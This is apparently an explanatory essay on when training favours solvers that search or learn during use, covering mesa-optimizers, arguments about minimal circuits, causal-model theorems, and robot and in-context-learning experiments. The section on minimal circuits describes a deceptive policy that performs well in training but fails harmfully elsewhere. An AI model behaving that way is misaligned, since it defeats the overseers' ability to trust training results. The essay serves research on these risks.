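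Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, later gave a reason why more training might have the opposite effect. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, he pointed to evidence that networks trained well after they fit their data can arrive at simpler solutions. A search procedure is a compact way to encode a complicated policy, so a preference for simplicity could favour it. He conceded that developers don't usually train that far. The toy model leaves out simplicity, but Hubinger and colleagues make a separate argument based on it, which can apply even to a single complicated maze.

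The paper describes its model as a sketch with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Its footnotes list several limitations that matter a good deal: N is vague, f is only roughly independent of N, and limited computing power caps x.

### Counting the types of instance

Suppose the cities in one set share a general layout but differ in every street, while another set contains two kinds of city, and cities of the same kind are alike. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear which set has the larger N. They suggest holding variety fixed at every level but one and asking what happens as the variety at that level changes.

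The assumption that every type needs a distinct policy is harder to fix, because real tasks overlap. Suppose that out of every 100 bits of tuning, 95 help only one type and 5 help all of them. Even this little sharing makes tuning as effective as it would be with fewer than 20 separate types, however many there are, and with the same P and f the best x never reaches 10. A portfolio has a similar effect if a few specialists can cover many types. For example, 20 specialists that cover 200 types between them reduce N to 20.

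Design effort does carry over between tasks in at least some real systems. *optimize_anything* (2026) describes a tool that improves programs, prompts and other text by proposing new versions and scoring them. In one mode, it works on several tasks together, such as speeding up different operations on a graphics processor. It keeps a shared pool of candidates, so a trick found for one operation can be the starting point for another, and then picks the best candidate for each operation. On the graphics-processor tasks, this mode converged faster and solved more problems than separate runs did, but it still produced one specialised program per task. In this case, varied tasks did not require the designer to divide its effort cleanly among them or to produce a general solver.

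How much N matters also depends on how the designer combines scores. The toy model maximises the minimum performance, so every type gets an equal share of tuning. A designer who maximises the average would instead tune where it raises the average most. If one type makes up half of all instances, and each bit raises performance by the same amount whichever type it is used for, the designer should tune for that type alone. The best x is then the same as for N = 2, even if there are thousands of rarer types.

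### The cost of building a searcher

In the toy model, a solver capable of 50 bits of optimisation takes the same effort to build whether it will face two types of instance or two hundred. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever one applies it.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version thought this plainly false. Many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure. Finding the longest path through a network, for example, is hard in general but easy if the connections all run one way and never form a loop. An efficient search exploits such structure, but somebody has to build it in, and it differs between environments. The commenter also questioned whether the two kinds of effort simply add up. If the designer has already ruled out seven-eighths of the possible routes,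 the solver must be given that information, or it will use its first three bits to rule them out again.

One of the co-authors agreed that f would vary with the environment, but expected this to be mostly because environments differ in how much optimisation they demand, and less because they differ in how hard it is to build an optimiser. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

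Whether the argument works depends on how this disagreement is resolved. Suppose f grows in proportion to N, so that f(x) = x²N/20. This gives the same values as before when N = 20, and values ten times as large when N = 200. The best x is then 10 in both cases, so adding types does not favour more run-time optimisation. If f grows more slowly than N, adding types still favours more run-time optimisation, but less strongly.

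A theorem in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) supports both sides of this argument. It compares a planner that has learned how to adjust its search with searches that use the same settings for every task. If different groups of tasks need incompatible settings, and some technical conditions hold, a sufficiently expressive learned planner strictly outperforms every fixed configuration. Adjusting the search at run time therefore helps when tasks vary, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect. But the theorem also implies that a single unchanging search procedure does not work equally well on all tasks, and it does not account for the resources needed to build the better planner.

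The same forum commenter also pointed out that search generalises well only if the solver can work out what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. A route planner with an accurate map already has most of this information. The programs that learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no simulator to consult, and their developers relied mainly on training instead of adding an explicit search. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger likewise guessed that the Dota program was mostly a collection of heuristics. If every new type of instance needs its own model, f should also include the work of building those models.

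### The cost of running one

The toy model counts what it takes to build a searcher but not the computation needed to run it. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objects to ignoring run-time computation, although he mainly disputes the argument from simplicity. A short program can be very slow. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, and Vendrov imagines one limited to 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation used to compare options is then unavailable for running a better policy directly.

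If each bit of run-time optimisation in the model displaces half a bit of direct skill, the best x at N = 100 falls from 50 to 25. If it displaces a whole bit, search is not worthwhile however many types there are. The rate of displacement probably depends on N, though, because rules of thumb that must serve hundreds of types are likely to be worse, so losing them matters less.

The computation required also depends on how the solver searches. A solver that compares candidates one at a time needs about a thousand comparisons for 10 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits, so nothing could reach the last row of the table that way. John Wentworth replies in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that good search instead breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves each by the same method. It also generates its own shortcuts, for instance by solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints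 removed. Wentworth expects training on varied tasks to favour these techniques because one compact procedure can be reused on many problems.

Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one, which excludes a person who solves a problem by analogy after considering a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth means any process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that it isn't clear what search is, let alone which algorithms networks learn. Vendrov's objection is strong against search in his narrow sense but mostly does not apply to search in Wentworth's broader sense.

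He also allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. A commenter on the forum version of the paper gave a more extreme example. A player starts with a random string and makes ten moves. Each move adds an A or a B, and the game then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. The player wins if the final code begins with a 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves win, so a solver that can compute the hash needs to test only about two on average to find a winning one. A solver that relies on rules of thumb wins half the time. In response, another commenter, who had claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance, limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but admitted having no definition of those.

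Vendrov's fixed compute budget applies to a network that answers in a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues had noted that a solver that can save intermediate results and return to them effectively has more time to compute. A reasoning model can do this by writing out its steps before answering, so the computation it needs at run time becomes a drawback to weigh rather than a hard limit.

### Getting there step by step

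Even if a solver that searches would score best, the design process still has to find it. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms improve a solver through small changes, so Hubinger and colleagues ask whether such a solver, which they call a mesa-optimizer, is *reachable*, meaning that a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. A search procedure has to generate options, judge them and pick one. A network that generates options but can't yet judge them may gain nothing from doing so, in which case nothing would favour keeping the unfinished part. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a significant portion of the algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit.

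Suppose that any useful search requires a fixed 2,500 bits, on top of the x² for its strength. Below N = 100, the designer does best with no run-time optimisation. At N = 100 the two approaches tie, and above it the best solver does at least 50 bits of run-time optimisation. If the variety increased gradually, the best amount of run-time optimisation would therefore stay at zero for a long time and then jump. A designer that can change the solver only in small steps might not make that jump even above N = 100.

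Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and memory lets a network build up a plan over several steps, so both lower the barrier to learning search. A commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to acquire many heuristics and then use them to search efficiently, and doubted that the choice is between pure search and none. If adding a little search to good heuristics already helps a little, search may develop gradually during training. Programmers can also build a search procedure into the system themselves, which removes much of the benefit of learning one.

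The barrier is much lower for a designer that writes programs, because it can write a complete search routine at once and a partial routine doesn't have to be useful. Vendrov suspects that an AI system generating code from a problem description would favour explicit search, as human programmers do. An AI system that writes route planners is a designer of this type, so neither reachability nor the tendencies of gradient descent offer much reassurance about what it would produce.

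### Would the smallest circuit search?

If search takes computation, then penalising computation might prevent it. Paul Christiano raised a version of this idea in *Open question* (2018), using Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a reasoner with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. Intuitively, it could not. If the daemon reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. Christiano warned that this is difficult to prove, partly because the daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part.

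Hubinger and colleagues made a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that a circuit cannot be a mesa-optimizer if it solves its problem with the fewest possible gates or with the shortest possible chain of gates from input to output.

Later that year, Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argued that diverse tasks undermine the hope behind Christiano's question. Hubinger starts from a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". He assumes that the smallest circuit that does well on all of them works by training a policy on the examples and then running it. He also assumes that on at least one task this training yields a deceptive policy, one that performs well in training but fails harmfully elsewhere. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by selecting one of them. The combined task requires the same things of a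 circuit as the set does, so the smallest circuit is the same as before, and on some inputs it runs a deceptive policy. The designer penalised the circuit's size, but nothing made the circuit apply a similar penalty to the policies it trained.

The argument depends on variety because, with only a few tasks, the smallest circuit might well be a lookup table that stores a finished policy for each. Every stored policy adds to the circuit's size, even when the circuit is facing a different task. If a stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks.

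One commenter still didn't see why the best circuit would train a policy when it could identify the task through a series of if-statements and run a policy already written for that task. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions, he said, that he would be surprised if anything beat step-by-step descent. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail there but expected very good heuristics to beat a general learning procedure.

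Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, or anything specific to deception. The proof shows that if a bad circuit is the smallest for some *set* of tasks, then a bad circuit is also the smallest for some *single* task. The argument therefore assumes that the smallest circuit for varied tasks would train its own policies, which is much the same assumption that the toy model is meant to support.

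### Search and learning again

The toy model assumes that the solver knows which instance it faces. Hubinger and colleagues describe a diverse environment as one where finding a good policy in advance takes a lot of computation, but finding one for a specific, known instance takes much less. The model fits a planner with a complete map of Rio, but not one that meets a locked gate without warning.

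N is therefore of little use for predicting whether learning helps. Learning nearly doubled the expected score in the two-gate depot, even though the depot has only two types of day and the toy model assigns just one bit in five thousand to run time at N = 2. With two hundred fully mapped cities, search could be very useful, but a planner would have nothing to learn because the cities contain no hidden variation.

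Networks trained to learn can also be hard to classify as mesa-optimizers. On AXRP, Hubinger named OpenAI's RL² as the closest thing to one in existing research. Its designers trained a network across many environments and left it to work out each new one as it went. It behaves like a learner, but nobody could tell in 2021 whether it compared options internally, and Hubinger guessed that most trained systems of the time did not.

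## Robustness to changed conditions

In both the two-gate depot and the toy model, the planner operates under the conditions in which its designer scored it. But a year later, the vans may be heavier, the roads icy and the warning signs replaced. A designer who wants good routes despite such changes must also score candidates under changed conditions. Two kinds of solver can do well on this test: a *robust* solver, which has one fixed design that tolerates a range of conditions, and an *adaptive* solver, which detects what has changed and responds to it.

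Control engineers face the same choice when they design an autopilot for an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel. In robust control, the engineer specifies a range of weights and looks for one fixed control law that keeps the aircraft stable throughout that range. In adaptive control, the autopilot estimates the weight from how the aircraft responds and keeps adjusting its settings. The robust autopilot usually flies less well at any given weight than one tuned for that weight. The adaptive autopilot can get closer to tuned performance, but it needs informative measurements and time to use them, and it may respond badly while its estimate is wrong.

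### When adjusting pays

Suppose a planner must decide how many minutes to allow for each of 20 deliveries. A delivery takes 4 minutes on a clear street and 8 in snow. Each spare minute adds a penalty of 1, and each minute of delay adds 3. The fixed allowance with the lowest worst-case penalty is 7 minutes, which gives a penalty of 3 per delivery in either weather. An adaptive planner might start at 7 minutes and then allow each later delivery the time the previous one took.

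| | Clear all day | Snow all day | Snow on every second street |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always allows 4 minutes** | 0 | 240 | 120 |
| **Always allows 7 minutes** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Copies the last delivery** | 3 | 3 | 159 |

If the weather lasts all day, adapting cuts the cost from 60 to 3. If snow ploughs have cleared every other street, each delivery gives the planner a wrong estimate for the next one, and adapting costs more than twice as much as using the fixed allowance. A more sophisticated planner could learn the alternating pattern.

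Adapting is therefore worthwhile when a condition lasts much longer than it takes to detect, unless one setting is good enough for all conditions or the first mistake ends the job. Worst-case scoring does not always favour learning. In the depot, a designer who judged by the worst day chose the learner, but here a designer who judges by the worst column chooses the fixed allowance.

Robot builders often seek robustness through *domain randomisation*, training a policy in many simulated worlds that differ in properties such as friction and mass. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), on balancing a pole on a moving cart, explains the reasoning. Nobody knows the physical parameters exactly, so the designer samples values around the best estimates, and the policy becomes less sensitive to any one of them.

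*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares a policy trained without randomisation to policies trained with it. In an unvaried simulation like the one it had trained in, the policy without randomisation survived about as often as the others but rode slightly slower. On the real bicycle, strong vibrations made it fall at once, a failure that the survival rates in simulation had not predicted.

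However, *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic movements, limits randomisation because too much of it can make a policy overly cautious or overly aggressive. *Towards Space-Based Environmentally-Adaptive Grasping* (2026) argues that randomisation alone usually leaves one policy to average over all the conditions, and instead gives the policy a short list of numbers describing the current environment. The policy can then adjust without having to work out the conditions for itself, which helps when a robot carries out a whole movement without feedback.

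### The sign and the queue

Even a solver that knows exactly what has changed may not know how to respond. Suppose an electronic warning sign stands before a bridge, and the planner has to predict each morning whether there is a queue. Let X = 1 if the sign is lit and Y = 1 if there is a queue. A queue forms on 40% of mornings, and X matches Y with probability 0.9. The company's records then contain these proportions:

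| | Queue (Y = 1) | No queue (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign lit (X = 1)** | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| **Sign dark (X = 0)** | 0.04 | 0.54 |

When the sign is lit, the probability of a queue is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = \frac{0.36}{0.36+0.06} \approx 0.86$$

The best planner predicts a queue when the sign is lit and no queue when the sign is off, and its prediction is right on 90% of mornings.

Suppose an engineer switches the sign on for maintenance, so that X = 1 regardless of the traffic. The best prediction now depends on why the sign and the queue used to occur together. If drivers brake when they see the lit sign, and the braking causes the queue, then X causes Y. The probability of a queue is still 0.86, so the planner should predict one. If instead a sensor in the road lights the sign when traffic backs up, then Y causes X, and the lit sign is no longer evidence of a queue because the engineer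 has disconnected it from the traffic. The probability of a queue returns to 0.4, so the planner should predict no queue.

Both explanations produce the same four proportions, so no number of ordinary mornings can show which one is right. A planner that keeps following the sign gets the best possible score on the unshifted test. But if the sensor explanation is true, that planner will be right only 40% of the time during maintenance, when it could have been right 60%. Its *regret*, the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one, is then 0.2.

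### What a robust policy has to encode

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any solver that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned, at least approximately, which variables cause which.

They represent the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The solver observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its score, or utility, depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The environment changes through *local interventions*, each of which replaces a variable's value by a function of that value alone. Forcing the sign on and adding five minutes to every trip are both local interventions. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with given probabilities.

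The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the score, so the planner's forecast cannot cause a queue. The second is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the variables. Richens and Everitt also assume that each variable has finitely many values, that the network includes all common causes, and that anyone trying to recover the network already knows the scoring rule.

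Theorem 1 is about perfect solvers. In almost all environments, given an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, one can work out the causal arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence the score. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where one variable changes the spread of the outcomes but never their average.

Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the solver's regret is at most δ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate network, in which each probability P′ is close to the true one:

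$$|P'(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

Here $v_i$ is a value of one variable and $\text{pa}_i$ gives the values of its direct causes. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may omit arrows for weak causes, but it contains no false arrows.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal network can find the best policy after any such change and for any scoring rule based on the same variables. If the network is slightly wrong, the resulting regret is proportionally small. Learning an approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts.

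### Recovering the model from the decisions

The proof treats the solver as a black box and depends on finding the point at which its best decision changes. Suppose the planner scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p* be the unknown probability of a queue when someone forces the sign on, and suppose the planner predicts a queue in that situation. An experimenter mixes two interventions: with probability *q* she only forces the sign on, and with probability 1 − *q* she also closes the road upstream, which guarantees that there is no queue. She tells the planner *q* but not which intervention she has applied.

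Predicting a queue has an expected score of *qp*, and predicting no queue has an expected score of 1 − *qp*. The two are equal when

$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{2p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{2\,q_{\text{crit}}}$$

The experimenter varies *q* and notes where the prediction changes. If it changes at *q* = 0.583, then *p* is 0.86. If the planner instead predicts no queue when the sign is forced on, she mixes in a forced queue. If the prediction then changes at *q* = 0.833, the probability of no queue is 0.6, so *p* is 0.4.

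She repeats the procedure with the sign forced off. If drivers react to the sign, the probability of a queue drops to 0.07, and this difference shows that there is an arrow from sign to queue. If a sensor controls the sign, the probability stays at 0.4. She learns what affects the traffic using only the planner's predictions and her knowledge of the scoring rule, without ever observing the traffic. The general proof starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes, so each step has only one unknown probability.

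An imperfect planner whose regret can be as large as δ may flip slightly early or late, at any point where the two predictions' expected scores differ by at most δ. The estimate of *p* then lies between *p*/(1 + δ) and *p*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.05 and the true value of *p* is 0.86, the estimate lies between about 0.82 and 0.91.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The probabilities, scoring rule and direction of causation were all chosen at random. They simulated an imperfect solver by letting it choose at random whenever the worse decision was still within the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, while guessing the direction would succeed half the time.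 The test checks the mathematics in the simplest possible setting, with artificial solvers instead of trained ones, so it doesn't measure how well the procedure would work on a neural network.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns solvers that know which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and must work out its effects on diseases and symptoms. They point out that the conclusion also applies to solvers that aren't told about a shift, because a solver that copes without being told could also cope after being told, by ignoring the information. The harder task therefore requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

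The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most robot control, because each movement changes the situation for the next. Forecasts and medical diagnoses usually satisfy it. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to the excluded cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorems also require robustness to a very large set of shifts, which includes every mixture of local interventions on every variable. A solver that is robust to only a few shifts may encode just part of the network.

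The theorem is about what a policy encodes, and it does not show that the solver learns or reasons during use. A designer who already understood the sign could store the best prediction for each of a thousand interventions in a table. The table would approximately encode the causal facts, but it would still be a stored policy. Robustness to known shifts therefore requires someone to learn the causal facts, but the designer can do all of that learning in advance.

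The designer also needs suitable data. A company with records only from ordinary mornings cannot reliably produce a robust planner, however much its objective rewards one, because those records don't distinguish between the two explanations of the sign. Records from other conditions can help. For example, if the sign is lit more often than usual during a week when roadworks cause extra queues, that is evidence for the sensor explanation, even if nobody recorded which mornings had queues.

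Theorem 3 also implies that a planner with a single task, such as predicting queues, may need a causal model that someone could use for quite different tasks involving the same roads. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might help explain how general competence arises from narrow training objectives. But a planner that encodes such a model may be unable to apply it to another task.

### Average regret and hidden regimes

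Bounding regret under every possible shift is a strong requirement, and designers usually score solvers by their average performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case bound with a bound on average regret over a distribution of tests. The solver may also randomize its choices, its actions may change the environment, and some of the results apply when it observes only part of the environment's state.

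Nayebi reduces prediction to betting. A test specifies some future actions and an event, such as "send the next van over the bridge, and it arrives late". The solver bets for or against the event, and then the actions take place. Let *m* be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let *w* be the probability that the solver places the worse bet. Its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable score, is

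$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with probability 0.9, *m* is 0.4 and the fraction is about 0.89. A solver with 5% regret on such a bet therefore chooses the worse side less than 6% of the time. When the probability is near one half, choosing the worse side adds almost no regret, so the regret bound is weak evidence of what the solver has learned.

The same formula shows when a solver needs memory. Suppose a city's snow ploughs are either working or on strike, and the planner cannot see which. It observes the same light snow on two mornings, one after a week of quick deliveries and the other after a week of slow ones. The next van has a 10% chance of being late on the first morning and a 90% chance on the second. A planner with the same memory state on both mornings must place the same bet on both, so on average it places the worse bet half the time. Its average regret is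 then at least 0.44, and it can achieve low regret only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

Nayebi applies this to mixtures of *regimes*, meaning hidden conditions that persist for a while, like the strike. If two regimes can produce the same latest observation but call for opposite confident bets on the same test, a solver with low average regret must remember something about the current regime. Low regret doesn't require this memory if the regimes call for the same bet, or if the tests on which they differ are very rare.

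This result goes beyond Theorems 1 to 3 because the designer can no longer work out the whole solution in advance. No table that uses only the latest observation will score well, and the solver has to collect information while it works. But one bit of memory can be enough, as in the two-gate depot.

Average regret is only a partial substitute for the worst-case bound. Simple bets show whether an event is more likely than not, but not whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by having the solver compare each event with lotteries of various known odds. When the solver sees the whole state, its choices on suitable goals reveal the approximate effect of each action on the next state, but they do not generally reveal the causal relations between variables within the same state. For example, if the sign and the queue are recorded at the same moment, we may still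 not know which one affects the other.

Nayebi also cautions that no theorem about performance can guarantee that a solver will make distinctions its tests never require. For example, a designer who never scores the planner during a strike has no reason to expect it to distinguish a strike from normal conditions.

### From Rubik's cube to unfamiliar robots

These theorems describe solvers that already have low regret. Whether training produces such solvers is an empirical question. The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019), which trained a network entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software chose which faces of the cube to turn, and the network had to move the fingers. The network had a memory that it updated at every step, but it did not receive the values of friction, gravity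 or the cube's size.

The researchers introduced *automatic domain randomisation*. Training starts in one simulated environment, with parameters based on measurements of the real hand. The procedure then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. If the policy does well enough the range widens, and if it does badly the range shrinks. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. They measured the breadth of the ranges by their average logarithm,

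$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^{H} - \phi_i^{L}\right)$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and the two φ's are the upper and lower ends of each range. They first tried the method on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions, with a maximum of 50 successes per trial.

| Training ranges | Breadth (H) | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
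|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen by hand** | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| **Automatic, small** | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| **Automatic, medium** | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| **Automatic, large** | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| **Automatic, largest** | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on hand-chosen ranges and the one trained on the large automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. They scored about equally in simulation, but the policy trained on the broader, automatic ranges did about five times as well on the real hand. The rest of the trend is harder to interpret because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one training run, so the broader ones had also trained for longer, and the largest also used more computing power. Each policy had only ten trials on the real hand.

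The best Rubik's cube policy was trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. It was tested on a full scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube. It completed the scramble in two of ten trials when it used sensors inside the cube, but never when it used only cameras.

Akkaya and colleagues predicted that a network with memory would begin to learn during use once there were too many environments to memorise a solution for each. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy flipped the cube faster with practice, and its time per flip fell by 1.6 seconds from the first flip to about 4 seconds by the end. When they wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a finger joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually fell.

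They also trained a second network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, the memory held almost no information about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After the policy had handled the cube for a while, the second network predicted this correctly more than 80% of the time. It did much worse at predicting the cube's mass, perhaps because mass matters less for this task. This fits Nayebi's result, which requires memory only for what affects the right action. The experiments are good evidence that the policy adapted, but they do not measure how much of its success on the real hand came from adapting and how much from tolerance.

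Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the idea to whole bodies in *LocoFormer*, training one policy to walk or roll in thousands of randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of its body and must work out how to move from recent experience. Earlier walking policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history, whereas this one can use many seconds, including previous attempts that ended in a fall.

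Researchers at the robotics company Skild AI tested it in simulation on ten real robot models that it had not trained on. The score was the average progress towards a goal, with a maximum of 1.

| Policy | Average score on ten robots |
|---|---|
| **Specialist trained on that robot** | 0.99 |
| **LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice** | 0.98 |
| **LocoFormer without practice** | 0.96 |
| **Policy given a description of the body, with a short memory** | 0.78 |
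| **Policy with an older type of memory network** | 0.37 |

The policy with the older type of memory network mostly failed, even though it trained on the same varied robots. Broad conditions can therefore reward adaptation without producing a solver capable of it. The body description helped, but a policy with that description and only a short memory almost completely failed on one two-legged robot without ankles. LocoFormer scored 0.87 on that robot at first and 0.96 after practice.

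Liu and colleagues locked a knee, attached stilts and jammed the wheels on real robots, and the policy adapted and kept them moving. These were demonstrations, with smaller samples than the simulated tests. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) proposes a similar use of failure for robots that act on language instructions and camera images. Its designers alter the hardware during training, record the robot's attempts, and teach the policy to use those records to correct its movements.

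The specialists in the LocoFormer comparison still scored slightly higher on average, even though the tests varied terrain and physical parameters. For a company that makes only one kind of robot and repairs it promptly, a specialist is at least as good. Adaptation is more useful when the robot's body changes in ways the company did not prepare for, and an objective rewards adaptation only if the tests include such changes.

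## Adapting to new problem instances

In the robot-hand experiments, broader training was mostly also longer, so the results can't show how much variety a network needs before it begins to learn during use. Researchers can isolate the effect of variety in smaller experiments, where they train the same network in the same way on ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand tasks and then test whether it can learn a new one.

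### Memorising, identifying and learning

Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every image by the same new random matrix, which destroys the images' spatial layout. They also reshuffled the labels, so every seven might be labeled "two". A solver can still learn to sort the scrambled images because images of the same digit resemble one another more than they resemble images of other digits.

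The solver was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can use all its earlier input when producing each answer. It received a series of 100 scrambled images from one task and had to predict each image's label before the label was shown. Gradient descent minimised the total error over the series. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement between the first image and the last had to come from the examples.

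The researchers measured this improvement on tasks from the training set, on new scramblings of the digits, and on scrambled pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection. With few training tasks, the network only memorised. With more, it reached task identification, and with many, it also improved on new scramblings and on the clothing pictures. This last phase required at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks and a large enough network.

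The next table gives the accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10%. The transformer and the LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, had been trained only on scrambled digits. The last column shows an ordinary classifier trained from scratch with gradient descent on the same 99 examples.

| Test images | Transformer | LSTM | Classifier trained from scratch |
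|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| **Clothing** | 62% | 28% | 51% |
| **Japanese characters** | 53% | 18% | 38% |
| **Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10)** | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| **Photographed house numbers** | 15% | 11% | 10% |

The transformer learned to classify images of clothing and Japanese characters from examples faster than gradient descent did, even though it had trained on neither. It learned very little about photographs, which are hard to classify from 99 examples without prior knowledge. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network already trained on photographs, so the learning procedure, though general, still needed useful features.

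The LSTM's poor scores are probably due to its small memory. Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network and found that the amount of information a network could carry forward through a series predicted its learning ability much better than its number of weights did. A solver that learns while it works has to store what it has learned. An LSTM stores this in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the length of the series. Limited memory may also explain why the walking policy with an older type of memory did so badly on unfamiliar robots.

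Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, changing only the random seed. At around 6,000 tasks, the seed determined whether the network memorised its training tasks or learned to solve new ones, and almost no runs fell in between. With more tasks, every run produced a network that could learn new tasks.

Adding tasks also made training harder. In one run the error barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply, and this plateau lasted longer with more tasks. Runs with too many tasks were still on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label order for some of the examples in every training step. The network first memorised this easier part and then learned the general solver, so some narrowness in the training data helped gradient descent to reach it.

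### A test with known best answers

Nobody knows the best possible way to classify scrambled digits, so the image experiments can't show how close a network came to it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem where the best answers are known. In courier terms, suppose that eight measurements, such as rain, traffic and parcel weight, affect how late a van is, and that each city has its own eight numbers saying how much each measurement matters. The network sees up to 16 deliveries from one city and predicts each delay from the deliveries before it. Mathematically,

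$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

where x holds the eight measurements, w the city's eight numbers, and ε is random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A task is one value of w. The researchers drew M values of w from a bell-shaped distribution, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on new values from the same distribution.

They compared the network with two reference estimators. The first keeps a list of all M training tasks. It weights each task by how well it fits the deliveries so far, and averages:

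$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

No estimator has a lower expected error on the training tasks. The second, called ridge regression, has no list. It fits w to the deliveries directly and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

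X contains the measurements from all the deliveries so far, y contains their delays, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression has the lowest expected error on new tasks.

A version with one measurement shows the difference. Suppose warm weather slows the vans in a beach town (w = 1) and speeds them up in a city that empties every summer (w = −1), and the training set contains only these two places. Every delivery is on a day with x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero. The entries are the estimates of w.

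| Deliveries seen | Beach town (w = 1), list | Beach town (w = 1), ridge | New town (w = 2), list | New town (w = 2), ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| **4** | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| **16** | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

The list identifies the beach town after one delivery, while ridge regression needs several to come close. In the new town, the list gives its nearest stored answer and never improves on it.

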